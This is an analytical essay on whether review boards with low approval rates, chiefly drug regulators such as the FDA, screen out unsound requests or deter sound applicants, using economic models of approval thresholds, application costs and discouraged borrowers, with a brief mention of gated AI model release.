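# Review boards that rarely approve requests, and whether they screen risk or deter applicants

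## What these boards do and what an approval rate can show

A review board decides whether a product, project or release may go ahead, or whether someone may waive a rule. It can be a national agency, a permit office or a small committee inside a company. Some boards approve only a small share of the requests they receive, and others approve few because they receive few. Defenders of such boards tend to see the low numbers as a sign of rigour, while critics see them as a sign of obstruction.

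Drug regulation is the best-documented case. In 1937 the American firm S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep infections, after its laboratory had tested the flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, recounts that the liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded the next year with a law that made firms submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they could sell a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to reject an application. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials of whether a drug works.

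Political scientists use the term approval regulation for this arrangement, in which nothing proceeds until a reviewer says yes. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it as a regime in which the regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on. Required testing and a veto can each exist without the other. A law can demand tests or audits and give nobody the power to refuse, and a town can charge a fee for a shop licence and grant one to everybody who pays. An earlier working paper, *A Theory of Approval Regulation* (Carpenter and Ting, 2004), emphasizes discretion and proof: the applicant has to make an empirical case, and the regulator is free to find it too weak. That definition covers many kinds of permit and licence, including building permits for wetlands, grazing permits on federal land, and alcohol licences in places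 where the applicant must show a need for another bar.

### The path of one request

A request starts in the eligible pool, which is every candidate that could have gone to the board, submitted or not. A rough count for American drugs comes from *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007), which assembled records on 32,216 compounds that firms had developed over about 30 years. Of these, 15,282 had not yet reached tests on humans.

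The next step is the decision to apply. A drug firm tests a compound on animals and then on people, in phases, while the FDA watches the trials. During this process the firm can continue testing, abandon the compound or file for approval, and its choice depends partly on what it expects the FDA to do. Carpenter and Ting had reliable clinical records for 16,723 compounds, and firms eventually submitted 2,789 of those, or 16.7%. The others had been abandoned or were unresolved. Measured against all 32,216 compounds, the share is nearer 9%. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of this kind of regulation lies in the experiments before the decision.

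A drug firm knows that it has to apply. In other systems, someone outside the board decides which cases must be referred to it. If a manager has to refer risky projects to a committee, for example, the committee will never hear of a project that the manager does not recognise as risky.

Applicants send the FDA a very large dossier, which the agency can refuse to file if it does not meet procedural requirements. The approval rate depends on whether these cases are counted as refusals. If the FDA files the dossier, a team of reviewers has six to ten months to reach a decision.

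Once a drug is on sale, the FDA collects reports of harm and can order more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. There is no comparable follow-up after a refusal, because patients do not take the drug.

The approval rate is the number of approvals divided by the number of requests decided. It leaves out possible requests that nobody submitted and requests that applicants withdrew before a decision.

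### Errors, screening and deterrence

A board can go wrong in two directions. A false approval is the approval of a candidate that the board should have refused. A false refusal is the refusal of a candidate that it should have approved. (Carpenter and Ting use the statisticians' names, Type I error for a false approval and Type II for a false refusal.)

Carpenter and Ting's example of a false approval is Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew worldwide in 2004 after a trial found double the rate of heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, suggested that its use in place of similar drugs had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. Critics of the FDA, on the other hand, have long cited the late arrival of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. One critic, William Wardell, estimated that the delay of one of them, alprenolol, caused more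 than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call this claim plausible, but note that Wardell used no rigorous statistical method and that they know of no replication.

There is less evidence on false refusals than on false approvals, because researchers can count the injuries from an approved drug, but a refused drug has no patients to count. Carpenter and Ting left false refusals out of their statistics largely for this reason. Most drugs approved abroad are eventually approved in the United States too, so very few refusals look wrong by comparison. Identifying drugs that every country wrongly rejected would take information that the regulators themselves presumably lacked. Carpenter and Ting think delay is a better measure, though also a difficult one. An approval rate doesn't measure delay, since a board that approves every request after five years has a rate of 100%.

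False approvals are easier to find, but the number depends heavily on what counts as one. Carpenter and Ting used a government audit of 196 drugs that the FDA approved between 1976 and 1985, half of which later needed serious label changes. They also looked at 1,071 drugs approved from 1984 onwards, of which 6.1% later left the market in at least one highly developed foreign country. The two samples cover different drugs and years, but much of the gap between 50% and 6% probably comes from the different definitions of a mistake.

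Both errors are defined by the approval threshold, the standard of evidence or justification that a request must meet. Carpenter and Ting count errors against the regulator's own standard and deliberately leave open whether that standard is the right one. The choice of standard matters in arguments about strict boards, because a patients' group that wants a lower threshold will see false refusals where the agency sees correct ones, even if they agree on every fact about the drugs.

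Screening and deterrence describe a board's effect on the whole pool of candidates. Screening separates sound candidates, meaning those that deserve approval, from unsound ones. The board can do this through its decisions, or applicants can do it themselves when those with weak cases choose not to apply. Deterrence keeps candidates from reaching the board, whether they are sound or unsound. A board does both if its reputation keeps unsound candidates away while sound ones keep coming. If sound and unsound candidates stay away in equal proportion, it deters without screening.

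### Boards that are easy to confuse

People call boards "strict" even when the boards have little in common. One kind receives many requests and refuses most of them, so an outsider can at least check a sample of the refusals for mistakes.

A board that receives very few requests offers no such sample. If it decides two requests in a year, its approval rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one different decision would change it by 50 percentage points. The board may receive few requests because there are few candidates, because the people responsible for referrals are not making them, or because possible applicants have concluded there is no point in applying. The number of requests alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

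Other boards approve nearly everything they see because applicants drop or repair the weak cases first, which can look like a rubber stamp from outside. *Certified Safe* describes the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new aircraft designs, which shows how repair can happen. A manufacturer such as Boeing or Airbus consults the agency before it formally applies. The two then design ground and flight tests of prototypes together, and the agency approves the design once it has verified that the aircraft complies with the rules. Engineers can work on a design flaw found in a load test long before it could become a ground for refusal, so one would expect few outright refusals at the end.

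The drug figures come closest to measuring how many candidates drop out before review, since five in six compounds with clinical records had not reached the FDA. But Carpenter and Ting do not report why firms abandoned particular compounds (no effect, side effects, lack of money) or what share of submissions the FDA approved. The figures therefore show that a lot of sorting happens before review, but not how much of it the FDA's threshold causes.

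A board with a high threshold can still have a high approval rate. For example, a board might approve 20 of 100 requests and then raise its threshold. If the weaker applicants notice and stop applying, it might next approve 15 of 30. Its approval rate would have risen from 20% to 50% even though it had become stricter.

### Three boards with the same approval rate

A hypothetical example shows the problem with the approval rate. Suppose three boards each have 100 eligible candidates, and each board approves 5% of the requests it decides.

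The accurate board receives all 100 candidates, approves the 5 that are sound, and refuses the other 95. The harsh board also receives all 100, of which 50 are sound, but it approves only 5 of these and wrongly refuses 45. The shunned board receives just 20 requests because 80 sound candidates stayed away. It correctly approves the one sound request and refuses the other 19.

| | Accurate board | Harsh board | Shunned board |
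|---|---|---|---|
| Sound candidates in the pool | 5 | 50 | 81 |
| Requests decided | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Approvals | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| False refusals | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Sound candidates never submitted | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Approval rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of all sound candidates approved | 100% | 10% | about 1% |

A little algebra explains why the bottom two rows can come so far apart. Let $s$ be the share of requests that are sound, $a$ the chance that the board approves a sound request, and $b$ the chance that it approves an unsound one. The approval rate is then

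$$r = s \cdot a + (1 - s) \cdot b$$

For the accurate board, $s$ is 0.05, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, which gives 5%. For the harsh board, $s$ is 0.5 and $a$ is only 0.1, which also gives 5%. A board that chose by lottery, with a one-in-twenty chance of approval, would have $a$ and $b$ both equal to 0.05 and would approve about 5% whatever the quality of the requests. The approval rate alone therefore cannot determine $s$, $a$ and $b$.

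Suppose an auditor rereads every file with perfect judgement and so learns $s$, $a$ and $b$. The auditor would find that 45 of the harsh board's 95 refusals were wrong, but would find no mistakes at the shunned board, where $s$, $a$ and $b$ are the same as at the accurate board. The audit would miss the shunned board's loss of 80 sound candidates, because it happened before there were any files.

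An auditor also cannot infer a loss just because 80 candidates stayed away. If all 80 were unsound, the shunned board would still receive the same 20 requests, approve the same one and hold the same records. But it would be approving every sound candidate in its pool, and its reputation would be sparing it 80 refusals. Its records therefore can't show whether it is excellent or ruinous, because that depends entirely on the candidates who never applied.

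Evaluating a board that approves or hears few requests requires knowing how many unsound candidates it stops from the whole eligible pool, and how many sound ones are lost because the board refused them or nobody submitted them. The same question applies to gated release, which means making an AI model available only after a review or only to approved users. In the United States in 2026, gated release took both forms. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes voluntary government review for up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners. Anthropic and OpenAI also limited access to selected organisations through their programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The developers controlled that access until the government began to decide who could have it, according to two unnamed sources in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now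 dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

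## The case that a high threshold keeps weak requests away

A board that hears from 20 of its 100 eligible candidates can't tell from its files whether the other 80 were sound. Supporters of strict boards have a reason to think that most of them were not. Before a drug company decides whether to pay for a final trial, it has seen its own laboratory results and early trials, so it usually knows more about the drug than the regulator does. If the final trial is expensive and a bad drug will probably fail it, a company with serious doubts does better to drop the drug. The regulator gets the benefit of those doubts without asking about them. (Asking wouldn't help, since a company with a bad drug has every reason to call it a good one.)

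The argument is strongest where bad candidates are plentiful. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, treats the supply of bad innovations as almost unlimited and the supply of good ones as limited. In his example, anyone could think up thousands of school reforms with no merit, and a few would look good by luck in a trial. A board that tested them all would approve those few. On this view, a board can't rely on its decisions alone and needs most bad ideas never to be submitted.

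### When it pays to apply

Suppose that applying costs $c$, which the applicant loses whatever the board decides. Approval brings a gain of $R$, and the chance of approval is $p$. On average the applicant gets back $p \times R$, so it pays to apply only if

$$p \times R > c$$

Dividing both sides by $R$ gives $p > c/R$, so a candidate with $c = 10$ and $R = 100$ should apply only if their chance $p$ is above 10%. A higher threshold lowers $p$ for every candidate. If the test is at all accurate, unsound candidates start with a lower $p$ and so fall below $c/R$ first.

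Take a pool of 100 sound and 100 unsound candidates, with $R$ = 100 and $c$ = 10, and three tests of increasing strictness.

| | Lenient test | Strict test | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval if sound | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Chance of approval if unsound | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Average profit from applying if sound | 70 | 20 | −2 |
| Average profit from applying if unsound | 10 | −8 | −9.9 |
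| Requests | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Approvals | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| False approvals | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| False refusals | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| Sound candidates never submitted | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under the lenient test, everybody applies, and 20 of the 100 approvals go to unsound candidates. Under the strict test, an unsound candidate would gain 2 on average from applying, at a cost of 10, so only the sound ones apply. The board approves 30 of them, and its 70 refusals are all false refusals. Under the strictest test, even a sound candidate would lose on average by applying, so nobody does.

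False approvals fall from 20 to 0 between the lenient and the strict test, and better screening accounts for 18 of those 20. If all 100 unsound candidates had applied anyway, the strict test would have passed only 2. Deterrence removed those 2 and saved the board 100 reviews. Deterrence would matter much more if the pool held 10,000 unsound candidates. If they all applied, a 2% error rate would let through 200 of them, against 30 sound ones, so the board would depend almost entirely on unsound candidates not applying. The importance of deterrence therefore depends largely on whether Tetenov is right about the supply of bad ideas in a given field.

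The test is also stricter than it needs to be to deter unsound candidates. They stop applying once their chance of approval drops below 10%, so a test that passed 9% of them would also have kept them away, and would presumably have approved more than 30 of the sound ones.

Under the same rule, if applicants judge their chances correctly and all face the same cost and gain, their average chance of approval is at least $c/R$, and so is the approval rate over many requests. A board that approves 5% of a large number of requests must have applicants whose cost is less than 5% of their gain from approval, or applicants who overrate their chances. For example, if a board gets 100 requests and approves only the 5 sound ones, applicants who each face a cost of 10 and a gain of 100 would together spend 1,000 to gain 500.

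Many requests with few approvals therefore suggest weak deterrence, cheap applications or mistaken hopes. Strong deterrence shows up as few requests. A defender who points to a large pile of refusals as proof that the board keeps bad projects away has the sign wrong, because those are the projects that it failed to keep away. (An empty inbox doesn't prove the opposite, of course, since the strictest test in the table produces one too.)

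### Tying the threshold to cost and profit

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to boards that judge by statistical tests. Such a board looks at a trial's p-value, the probability that a product with no effect would have done at least this well by luck. (This differs from $p$, the applicant's chance of approval.) If the board approves whenever the p-value is below 5%, about 5% of the products with no effect will pass.

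In their example, a drug trial costs \$10 million. An ineffective drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one 80% of the time. If approval is worth \$100 million, the owner of an ineffective drug can expect only \$5 million back and has no reason to run the trial. If approval is worth \$1 billion, the expected return is \$50 million, and it pays to submit a drug that the company knows is ineffective. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the test is as accurate as before.

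The regulator can respond by cutting the pass rate for ineffective drugs from 5% to 0.5%, so that they again lose money on average. The stricter test would normally stop some effective drugs too, since smaller p-value thresholds reduce true discoveries along with false ones, as *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) notes. The example doesn't give a figure for how many.

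In general, a pass/fail test deters an informed company with an ineffective product if the product's chance of passing is no higher than $c/R$. Bates and his co-authors call a scheme with this property incentive-aligned. They prove that when the regulator has no idea what share of the pool is ineffective, the schemes that do best against the worst possible pool are exactly the incentive-aligned ones. If ineffective products are profitable to submit, a pool made up almost entirely of them does the public net harm. Under an incentive-aligned scheme, the worst outcome is that nobody applies, which leaves the public neither better nor worse off.

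A board that refuses everything also satisfies this guarantee. But under the conditions of Tetenov's version of the model, a test that passes a useless innovation with probability exactly $c/R$ does better than a blanket refusal for some good innovations and no worse for any bad one. So the argument supports a threshold just high enough to make bad candidates unprofitable, but gives no reason to set it higher.

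*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* proposes a method for regulators who may not know $R$. The company receives a licence to earn up to a certain profit, rather than a plain yes or no, and the cap depends on the trial's result. The company can choose how the cap depends on the result, provided that an ineffective product would on average earn a cap no larger than the cost of the trial. (The method uses e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when a product has no effect, so multiplying an e-value by the trial's cost gives a permissible cap.) A company that wants the largest expected cap will use its private knowledge of the market to pick an all-or-nothing test with a false-approval chance of $c/R$, which is the threshold the regulator would have wanted.

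The same paper estimates what a company could expect to earn by submitting a placebo to the FDA, assuming the final (Phase III) trials cost \$50 million in total. The three rules in the table simplify FDA practice, which leaves reviewers a good deal of discretion.

| Rule | Chance that a placebo passes | Average profit if approval is worth \$1 billion | If worth \$10 billion | If worth \$100 billion |
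|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both successful | 0.0625% | −\$49 million | −\$44 million | +\$13 million |
| One trial with a strong result | 0.5% | −\$45 million | about 0 | +\$450 million |
| Two trials, either one successful | 4.94% | −\$1 million | +\$444 million | +\$4.9 billion |

Under the two-trial rule, seeking approval for a placebo is a bad investment unless approval is worth more than about \$80 billion. The third rule is looser than what the FDA usually follows, although the agency did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial reached statistical significance and another didn't.

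These are calculations of what would be profitable, and nobody observed companies submitting placebos. Bates and his co-authors chose a low trial cost because a bluffing company would run the smallest, cheapest trial it could. They left out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who won't pay for a drug with weak evidence. All of these make a bad drug less profitable, so deterrence is probably stronger than the table suggests.

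For an ordinary drug, the numbers support a looser test than the FDA's. With \$1 billion at stake and a \$50 million trial, $c/R$ is 5%, which is 80 times the pass rate of the two-trial rule. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) puts the right level for an average Phase III trial at around 15%. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) says the FDA should loosen its standard for drugs worth \$1 billion to \$10 billion. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, by the same four researchers, warns that greatly loosening the standard could bring in too many unpromising candidates. Both positions can hold if the threshold varies with the drug's value, as the 2023 paper recommends. With a single threshold for all drugs, the regulator must choose between inviting bluffs on the most profitable ones and being needlessly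 strict with the rest.

### Counting the sound applicants who stay away

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) changes this kind of model in two ways. Applicants choose how large a trial to run and pay for each extra patient. The regulator counts it as an error when a sound product goes unapproved, whether the regulator refused it or the company never submitted it.

In the model, each threshold sets a quality cut-off, and companies apply only if their product is above it. Loosening the threshold lowers the cut-off. At one threshold, which Hossain and his co-authors call the critical p-value, the cut-off falls on the line between sound and unsound products. A stricter threshold deters every company with an unsound product, so there are no false approvals, but it also deters some companies with sound products. With a looser threshold, every company with a sound product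 applies, along with some whose products are unsound.

Tightening the test past the critical p-value therefore achieves nothing, because false approvals are already at zero and the number of sound products without approval can only stay the same or rise. The best threshold is never stricter than the critical one, however much more the regulator fears a false approval than a false refusal. I think this is the most useful result in this literature for arguments about strict boards, because it shows that even if the deterrence argument is entirely correct, more strictness beyond a certain point can only do harm.

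A looser threshold doesn't always make approval more likely, because applicants react to it. When the test gets easier, a company may save money by enrolling fewer patients, and the weaker evidence could cancel out the easier test. Hossain and colleagues raise this possibility, then prove that for a sound product whose owner applies, the chance of passing never falls, though it can stay the same.

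What can get worse is the record of sound products as a group. In one of their examples most sound products are only slightly better than the existing treatment. When the regulator loosens the threshold, many of these marginal products come in for the first time, and they fail more often than the stronger ones that were already applying. The share of sound products that apply and fail goes up, even though the share that goes without approval for any reason goes down. An auditor who read only the files would conclude that the board had become worse at recognising good products. (The effect depends on the pool. When most sound products are far better than the existing treatment, failures fall as the threshold loosens.)

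The paper also uses public figures on costs and revenues. Median fixed costs were about \$648 million for cancer drugs, \$141 million for heart drugs and \$886 million for vaccines. From the cost and revenue figures, Hossain and his co-authors calculate that the conventional 5% threshold is about right for a drug with the median revenue in its category. For a cancer drug that earns around \$5 billion, the critical p-value is between 10% and 20%.

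They say this validates the model, which seems generous. The cost and revenue figures are rough, and there is no data on which companies applied and which gave up. The model also assumes one test, while the FDA usually wants two successful trials, a standard much harder to meet by luck. The fixed costs include research and development, most of which a company has already spent by the time it decides on a final trial. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* counts only the final trials, at \$50 million, and so arrives at much stricter thresholds. The larger figure, which includes research and development, fits a company's decision to start developing a drug, while the smaller one fits its decision to submit a drug it already has.

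### Improving a candidate before submitting it

Supporters claim that strict boards also lead applicants to fix their candidates before submitting them, as aircraft manufacturers do. The models above don't cover such repairs. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* treats a product's quality as fixed, and *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* lets a company change only the amount of evidence.

Extending the rule for applying to cover repairs, though, gives a result less favourable to high thresholds than one might expect. The same three tests show this if the owner of an unsound candidate can pay to make it sound. Under the lenient test, the candidate is worth 10 to its owner unrepaired and 70 repaired, so the owner will pay up to 60 for the repair. Under the strict test, it is worth nothing unrepaired, because the owner wouldn't apply, and 20 repaired, so the owner will pay only up to 20. Under the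 strictest test, no repair is worth paying for.

In this example, raising the threshold makes owners less willing to improve their candidates. Their incentive to repair a candidate depends on how confident they are that it will pass if repaired and fail if not. A test that approved 80% of sound candidates and 2% of unsound ones would make a repair worth up to 70, more than any of the three tests in the table. Aircraft certification probably comes close to this, because the manufacturer knows in advance what the design has to withstand. A board that is merely hard to satisfy doesn't give owners the same incentive to make repairs.

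The case that strictness improves the evidence is stronger. In the model of Hossain and colleagues, a company with a sound product may run a smaller trial when the threshold is loose, because it needs fewer patients to pass. A company with an unsound product always runs the smallest trial allowed, since more data would only make the product's weakness clearer. A stricter test can therefore lead companies with good products to collect more data, which gives the board better evidence about the same drug.

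### What applicants have to know

In the simplest models applicants know exactly how good their products are. Real companies don't, and the 2023 paper by Bates and colleagues shows how far one can relax the assumption. Let $\tau$ be the highest chance that an ineffective product passes. A company that is unsure about its product applies only if its overall chance of approval is at least $c/R$. The chance that the product is both ineffective and approved is at most $\tau$. Dividing the second number by the first gives

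$$\text{share of approvals that are false} \le \frac{\tau R}{c}$$

For a drug worth \$1 billion under the two-trial rule, the limit is 1.25%. The companies' beliefs don't have to be correct, because as long as $\tau$ is below $c/R$, either false approvals are a small share of all approvals or the applicants are losing money as a group. Since drug companies stay in business, Bates and his co-authors infer that the companies aren't systematically losing money. The inference is weaker for a board whose applicants each apply once, such as a town's permit office, because new optimistic applicants can keep replacing those who lost money.

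The protection can also disappear suddenly. In one of the paper's examples, 1% of companies have a promising drug, with an 80% chance of being effective, and the other 99% have drugs they know are useless. A trial costs 1 and approval is worth 100. While $\tau$ is just under 1%, only the promising companies apply, and about 3% of approvals are false. At 1%, it becomes worthwhile for the others to apply too, and the share of false approvals jumps to about 93%. The example's pool is realistic in at least one respect, since the paper cites an estimate that companies abandon 30,000 drug candidates for every one that reaches Phase III.

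Uncertainty causes a different problem when an applicant has a small chance of a very large gain. A threshold that deters people who know their idea is bad may not deter this applicant. In Tetenov's example, an innovation has a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of being very good. Its owner earns nothing from approval if it is harmful and 10 if it is good, and the trial costs 0.5. The owner expects a profit of about 0.34 and goes ahead, while the regulator expects a small loss.

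Applicants who dislike risk are easier to deter. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) extends the limit on false approvals to these applicants and to those who don't know how much approval will earn them. But risk aversion can also keep sound candidates away, as can a cost that small applicants find harder to bear than large ones.

The cost also has to apply to each request. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, find that a regulator needs stricter thresholds when one fixed research cost covers several claims. If a company can reuse one dossier for ten requests, the last nine cost it almost nothing, and only a very high threshold would deter it from filing them. The regulator could instead charge for each request. Tetenov describes an extreme version with no threshold of evidence, in which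 the regulator requires applicants to spend as much as a worthless innovation would earn and approves everyone who does. This works in his model if good innovations earn their owners more than worthless ones.

A test must also distinguish sound candidates from unsound ones, and making it harder is not the same as making it more accurate. *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (Hancart, 2026) compares the effects of difficulty and accuracy in a model where two firms compete for candidates who know their own ability. In the basic version, the more accurate test attracts abler candidates, but the harder test attracts weaker ones. A firm with a harder test has to be more forgiving of low scores to get anyone to apply, and weak candidates benefit most from that. When places are limited or firms can offer higher pay, the harder test attracts abler candidates instead. Most review boards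 have no competitor, so the results may not apply to them directly, but they show that difficulty alone does not necessarily attract strong candidates.

Finally, applicants can respond only to a threshold they know. In Tetenov's model the regulator commits to a public rule before anybody applies, and in Shi and colleagues' model the regulator can't change the rule afterwards. Actual boards are less predictable. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* cites work by Janiaud and others suggesting that the FDA has no consistent standard for "substantial evidence" when it applies flexible criteria. Companies then have to guess their chances from past decisions. A company that overestimates its chances will submit a weak drug, which the regulator can refuse, but one that underestimates them may abandon a good drug that the regulator will probably never hear of.

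## The case that a high threshold turns away sound requests

Some applicants stay away because applying is too burdensome, because the decision takes too long, or because they doubt that the board will recognise a good request. Two applicants with equally good requests can differ on each of these points. People who defend a high threshold, however, assume that the requests it deters are mostly unsound.

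### Equal candidates, unequal costs

The strict test in the earlier example approves 30% of sound candidates. If approval is worth 100, the owner of a sound candidate can expect 0.3 × 100 = 30 from applying. A large applicant that pays 10 to apply gains 20 on average. A small applicant that has to pay 40 would lose 10 on average, so it doesn't apply, even though its candidate is just as sound.

The board didn't need the strict test to keep small applicants from submitting unsound candidates. The lenient test passes 20% of unsound candidates, so a small applicant with one would give up 40 to apply and expect only 20 in return. A small applicant with a sound candidate would expect 80 and apply. The strict test's only effect on this group is therefore to lose the sound candidates.

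The approval rate doesn't show this loss. If small applicants own half of the 100 sound candidates and don't apply, the board receives 50 requests instead of 100 and approves 15 instead of 30, so the rate is 30% either way. One remedy is to pay 15 of each small applicant's costs without changing the threshold. Applying would then cost them 25, and those with sound candidates would apply again. Those with unsound candidates would still stay away because they could expect only 2.

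A low reward can deter sound applications just as a high cost does. Hossain and colleagues point to drugs that earn little, including orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. If approval is worth only 25, a company with a sound drug can expect 7.5 under the strict test, less than even the large applicant's cost of 10.

Delay can cost far more than the application fee. Carpenter and Ting report that the FDA charged \$573,500 for a new drug application in the 2004 fiscal year. In 1992 the agency had estimated that a company might earn \$10 million on average for each extra month a drug was on sale. On those figures, a month's delay costs about 17 times the fee. A large company can usually absorb that, but Carpenter (2004) notes in *Protection without Capture* that delaying one product may cripple a start-up.

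Doubt matters more to an applicant who can't afford to lose. Bates and colleagues assume that applicants dislike risk, so some will turn down a gamble that would make money on average. Suppose that applicants value money by its logarithm, a common way to model risk aversion, and face the strict test at a cost of 10. For a firm with a sound candidate and total funds of 12, applying is worth as much as having about 6.5 for certain, so it doesn't apply. A firm with funds of 1,000 values the same gamble at about 1,019 and applies.

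### How a regulator's suspicion falls on different firms

Carpenter and Ting's 2007 article, the source of the counts of drug compounds, is mainly about a model of a firm and a regulator. The true quality of the firm's product is a number between 0 and 1 that neither player knows. The firm starts with a private estimate, either high or low, and the regulator knows only how common high estimates are.

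The firm has up to three turns. On each of the first two, it can submit the product, withdraw it or pay for an experiment, and the regulator sees whether the experiment succeeds or fails. On the third, it must submit or withdraw. If it submits, the regulator approves or refuses.

Approval earns the firm an amount equal to the product's quality, and the firm pays for each experiment and for the submission. The regulator gains that quality minus a fixed amount $k$, so it wants to approve only products whose expected quality exceeds $k$. Carpenter and Ting suggest that $k$ could be the margin that a public afraid of a product disaster would demand.

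Suppose the high estimate is 0.375, the low estimate is 0.25, and $k$ is 0.39, values that satisfy the model's conditions. One successful experiment raises the estimates to 0.44 and 0.33. The regulator would now like to approve the high product and refuse the low one, but both have the same public record of one experiment and one success.

If the regulator approved every product with that record, every firm with a low-quality product would submit it. The regulator therefore refuses some of these submissions at random, just often enough that a firm with a low-quality product does no better by submitting than by testing again. As a result, the regulator mistakenly refuses some high-quality products and approves some low-quality ones.

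A firm that can test cheaply has a good alternative to bluffing, so the regulator needs only a few refusals to deter it. A firm with expensive tests is more tempted to submit at once, so the regulator has to refuse it more often. After a short period of testing, false refusals therefore fall more heavily on firms with high testing costs, which Carpenter and Ting take to be the smaller and newer ones. False approvals are more common among the large firms.

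The result reverses when testing goes on for longer. Suppose the record shows a failure and then a success. A small firm, whose tests are expensive, would have had good reason to give up after the failure if its product were poor, so the regulator treats its persistence as a sign that the product is good. The regulator learns much less from the persistence of a large firm, which can test cheaply, so large firms now receive more of the false refusals and small firms more of the false approvals.

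The early disadvantage of small firms can be slight. Suppose a third of products in the numerical example are high and submitting costs 0.2. As the cost of experiments rises from almost nothing to the model's maximum, the chance of refusal after one success rises only from 20% to 22%. The chance after a failure and a success falls from 33% to 23%.

In the model, an expectation of refusal can also sustain itself. With the same numbers, including the threshold and costs, a second outcome is possible in which everybody expects the regulator to refuse early submissions, so nobody makes one. If one did arrive, the regulator would have no reason to think it better than average. It would refuse, because the average product with one success has an expected quality of 0.381, just below the 0.39 needed for approval. In this outcome, one product in eight goes through another experiment although it was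 already good enough.

Carpenter and Ting test the model on two samples of drugs that the FDA approved. They measure a firm's size by the number of drugs it had already taken towards human trials, and use later label changes and withdrawals abroad as signs of false approvals. Among larger firms with long development times, more experience went with fewer false approvals in both samples, as the model predicts. The estimate for foreign withdrawals looks doubtful because it implies that a typical increase in experience would remove 97% of the errors. For short development times, the model predicts the opposite pattern. They found it clearly only in a group of 18 drugs, and couldn't distinguish the effect from zero in a wider group of 34.

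These tests don't directly measure false refusals, since the FDA had approved every drug in the samples. In the model, no firm abandons a product that the regulator would have accepted. Carpenter and Ting keep costs low enough that cost alone never stops a firm, and say only that a longer version of the model might lead firms to drop potentially good products. Their article therefore supports the claim that a regulator can treat equally sound requests differently, but it doesn't show that small firms with sound products stay away.

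Carpenter's 2004 article gives another reason for unequal treatment. In its model, the regulator watches evidence about a product's safety accumulate and decides when to approve. Because an approval is hard to reverse, waiting is worthwhile while there is more to learn, and the regulator has less to learn about a firm it already knows. Firms that submit many products can therefore expect faster and likelier approvals, even if their reputation for safety is below average. No firm in the basic model has any political influence, so a large-firm advantage doesn't prove that the industry has captured the regulator. But the longer wait harms an unfamiliar firm with a good product just as much, whatever the regulator's motives.

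### Discouraged borrowers

*A Theory of Discouraged Borrowers* (Kon and Storey, 2003) describes good firms that need a bank loan but don't apply because they expect the bank to refuse. In this theory, the number of good firms discouraged depends on each firm's cost of applying, the bank's mistakes in telling good firms from bad ones, and the gap between the bank's interest rate and a moneylender's.

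Ferrando and Mulier (2015), in *The real effects of credit constraints*, simplify the model to two inequalities. Let $G$ be the firm's gain from the loan after interest and the value of its next-best option, $A$ the cost of applying, and $e$ the chance that the bank misjudges the firm. A good firm applies if

$$G > \frac{A}{1-e}$$

and a bad firm applies if

$$G > \frac{A}{e}$$

This is the earlier rule $p \times R > c$, where the reward is $G$ and the chance of approval depends on the bank's accuracy. If applying costs 2 and the bank misjudges 10% of firms, a good firm needs a gain of more than 2.2 to apply, and a bad firm needs more than 20. If the bank misjudges 40%, the figures are 3.3 and 5. Poor screening therefore deters good firms and attracts bad ones. For example, a good firm that would gain 3 applies only to the accurate bank, and a bad firm that would gain 6 applies only to the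 inaccurate one.

Kon and Storey find that discouragement peaks when the bank has some but not perfect information. A good firm need not fear refusal if the bank has perfect information, and a bank with no information presumably has no grounds for refusing one firm rather than another. If the same is true of review boards, a board that goes from knowing nothing about its applicants to knowing a little could discourage more of the sound ones.

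Earlier studies generally report more discouragement among small and young firms, although Christensen and Hain note in *The Decisions to not Apply for Finance* that the results are mixed, especially for age. They suggest that applying is more burdensome for such firms because they have little experience of raising money and a short track record. Such firms may also expect banks to find them hard to assess, and may lack confidence when dealing with a much more powerful lender. But in Christensen and Hain's own survey of firms in northern Denmark, firm characteristics did little to predict discouragement. The significant predictors were pessimism about the firm's financial performance and a high level of radical innovation.

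Christensen and Hain call discouragement "appropriate" if the bank would have refused the firm and "inappropriate" if it would have lent. This assumes the bank's judgement is correct, so a good firm that the bank would have wrongly refused counts as appropriately discouraged. The same problem affects Ferrando and Mulier's estimate that 61% of discouraged firms would have been refused and 8% would very likely have got a loan. Still, the estimate suggests that many discouraged firms judged their chances correctly. Han, Fraser and Storey (2009) also found, in *Are good or bad borrowers discouraged from applying for loans?*, that riskier American borrowers were more likely to avoid applying.

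### What a board can't learn from requests it never sees

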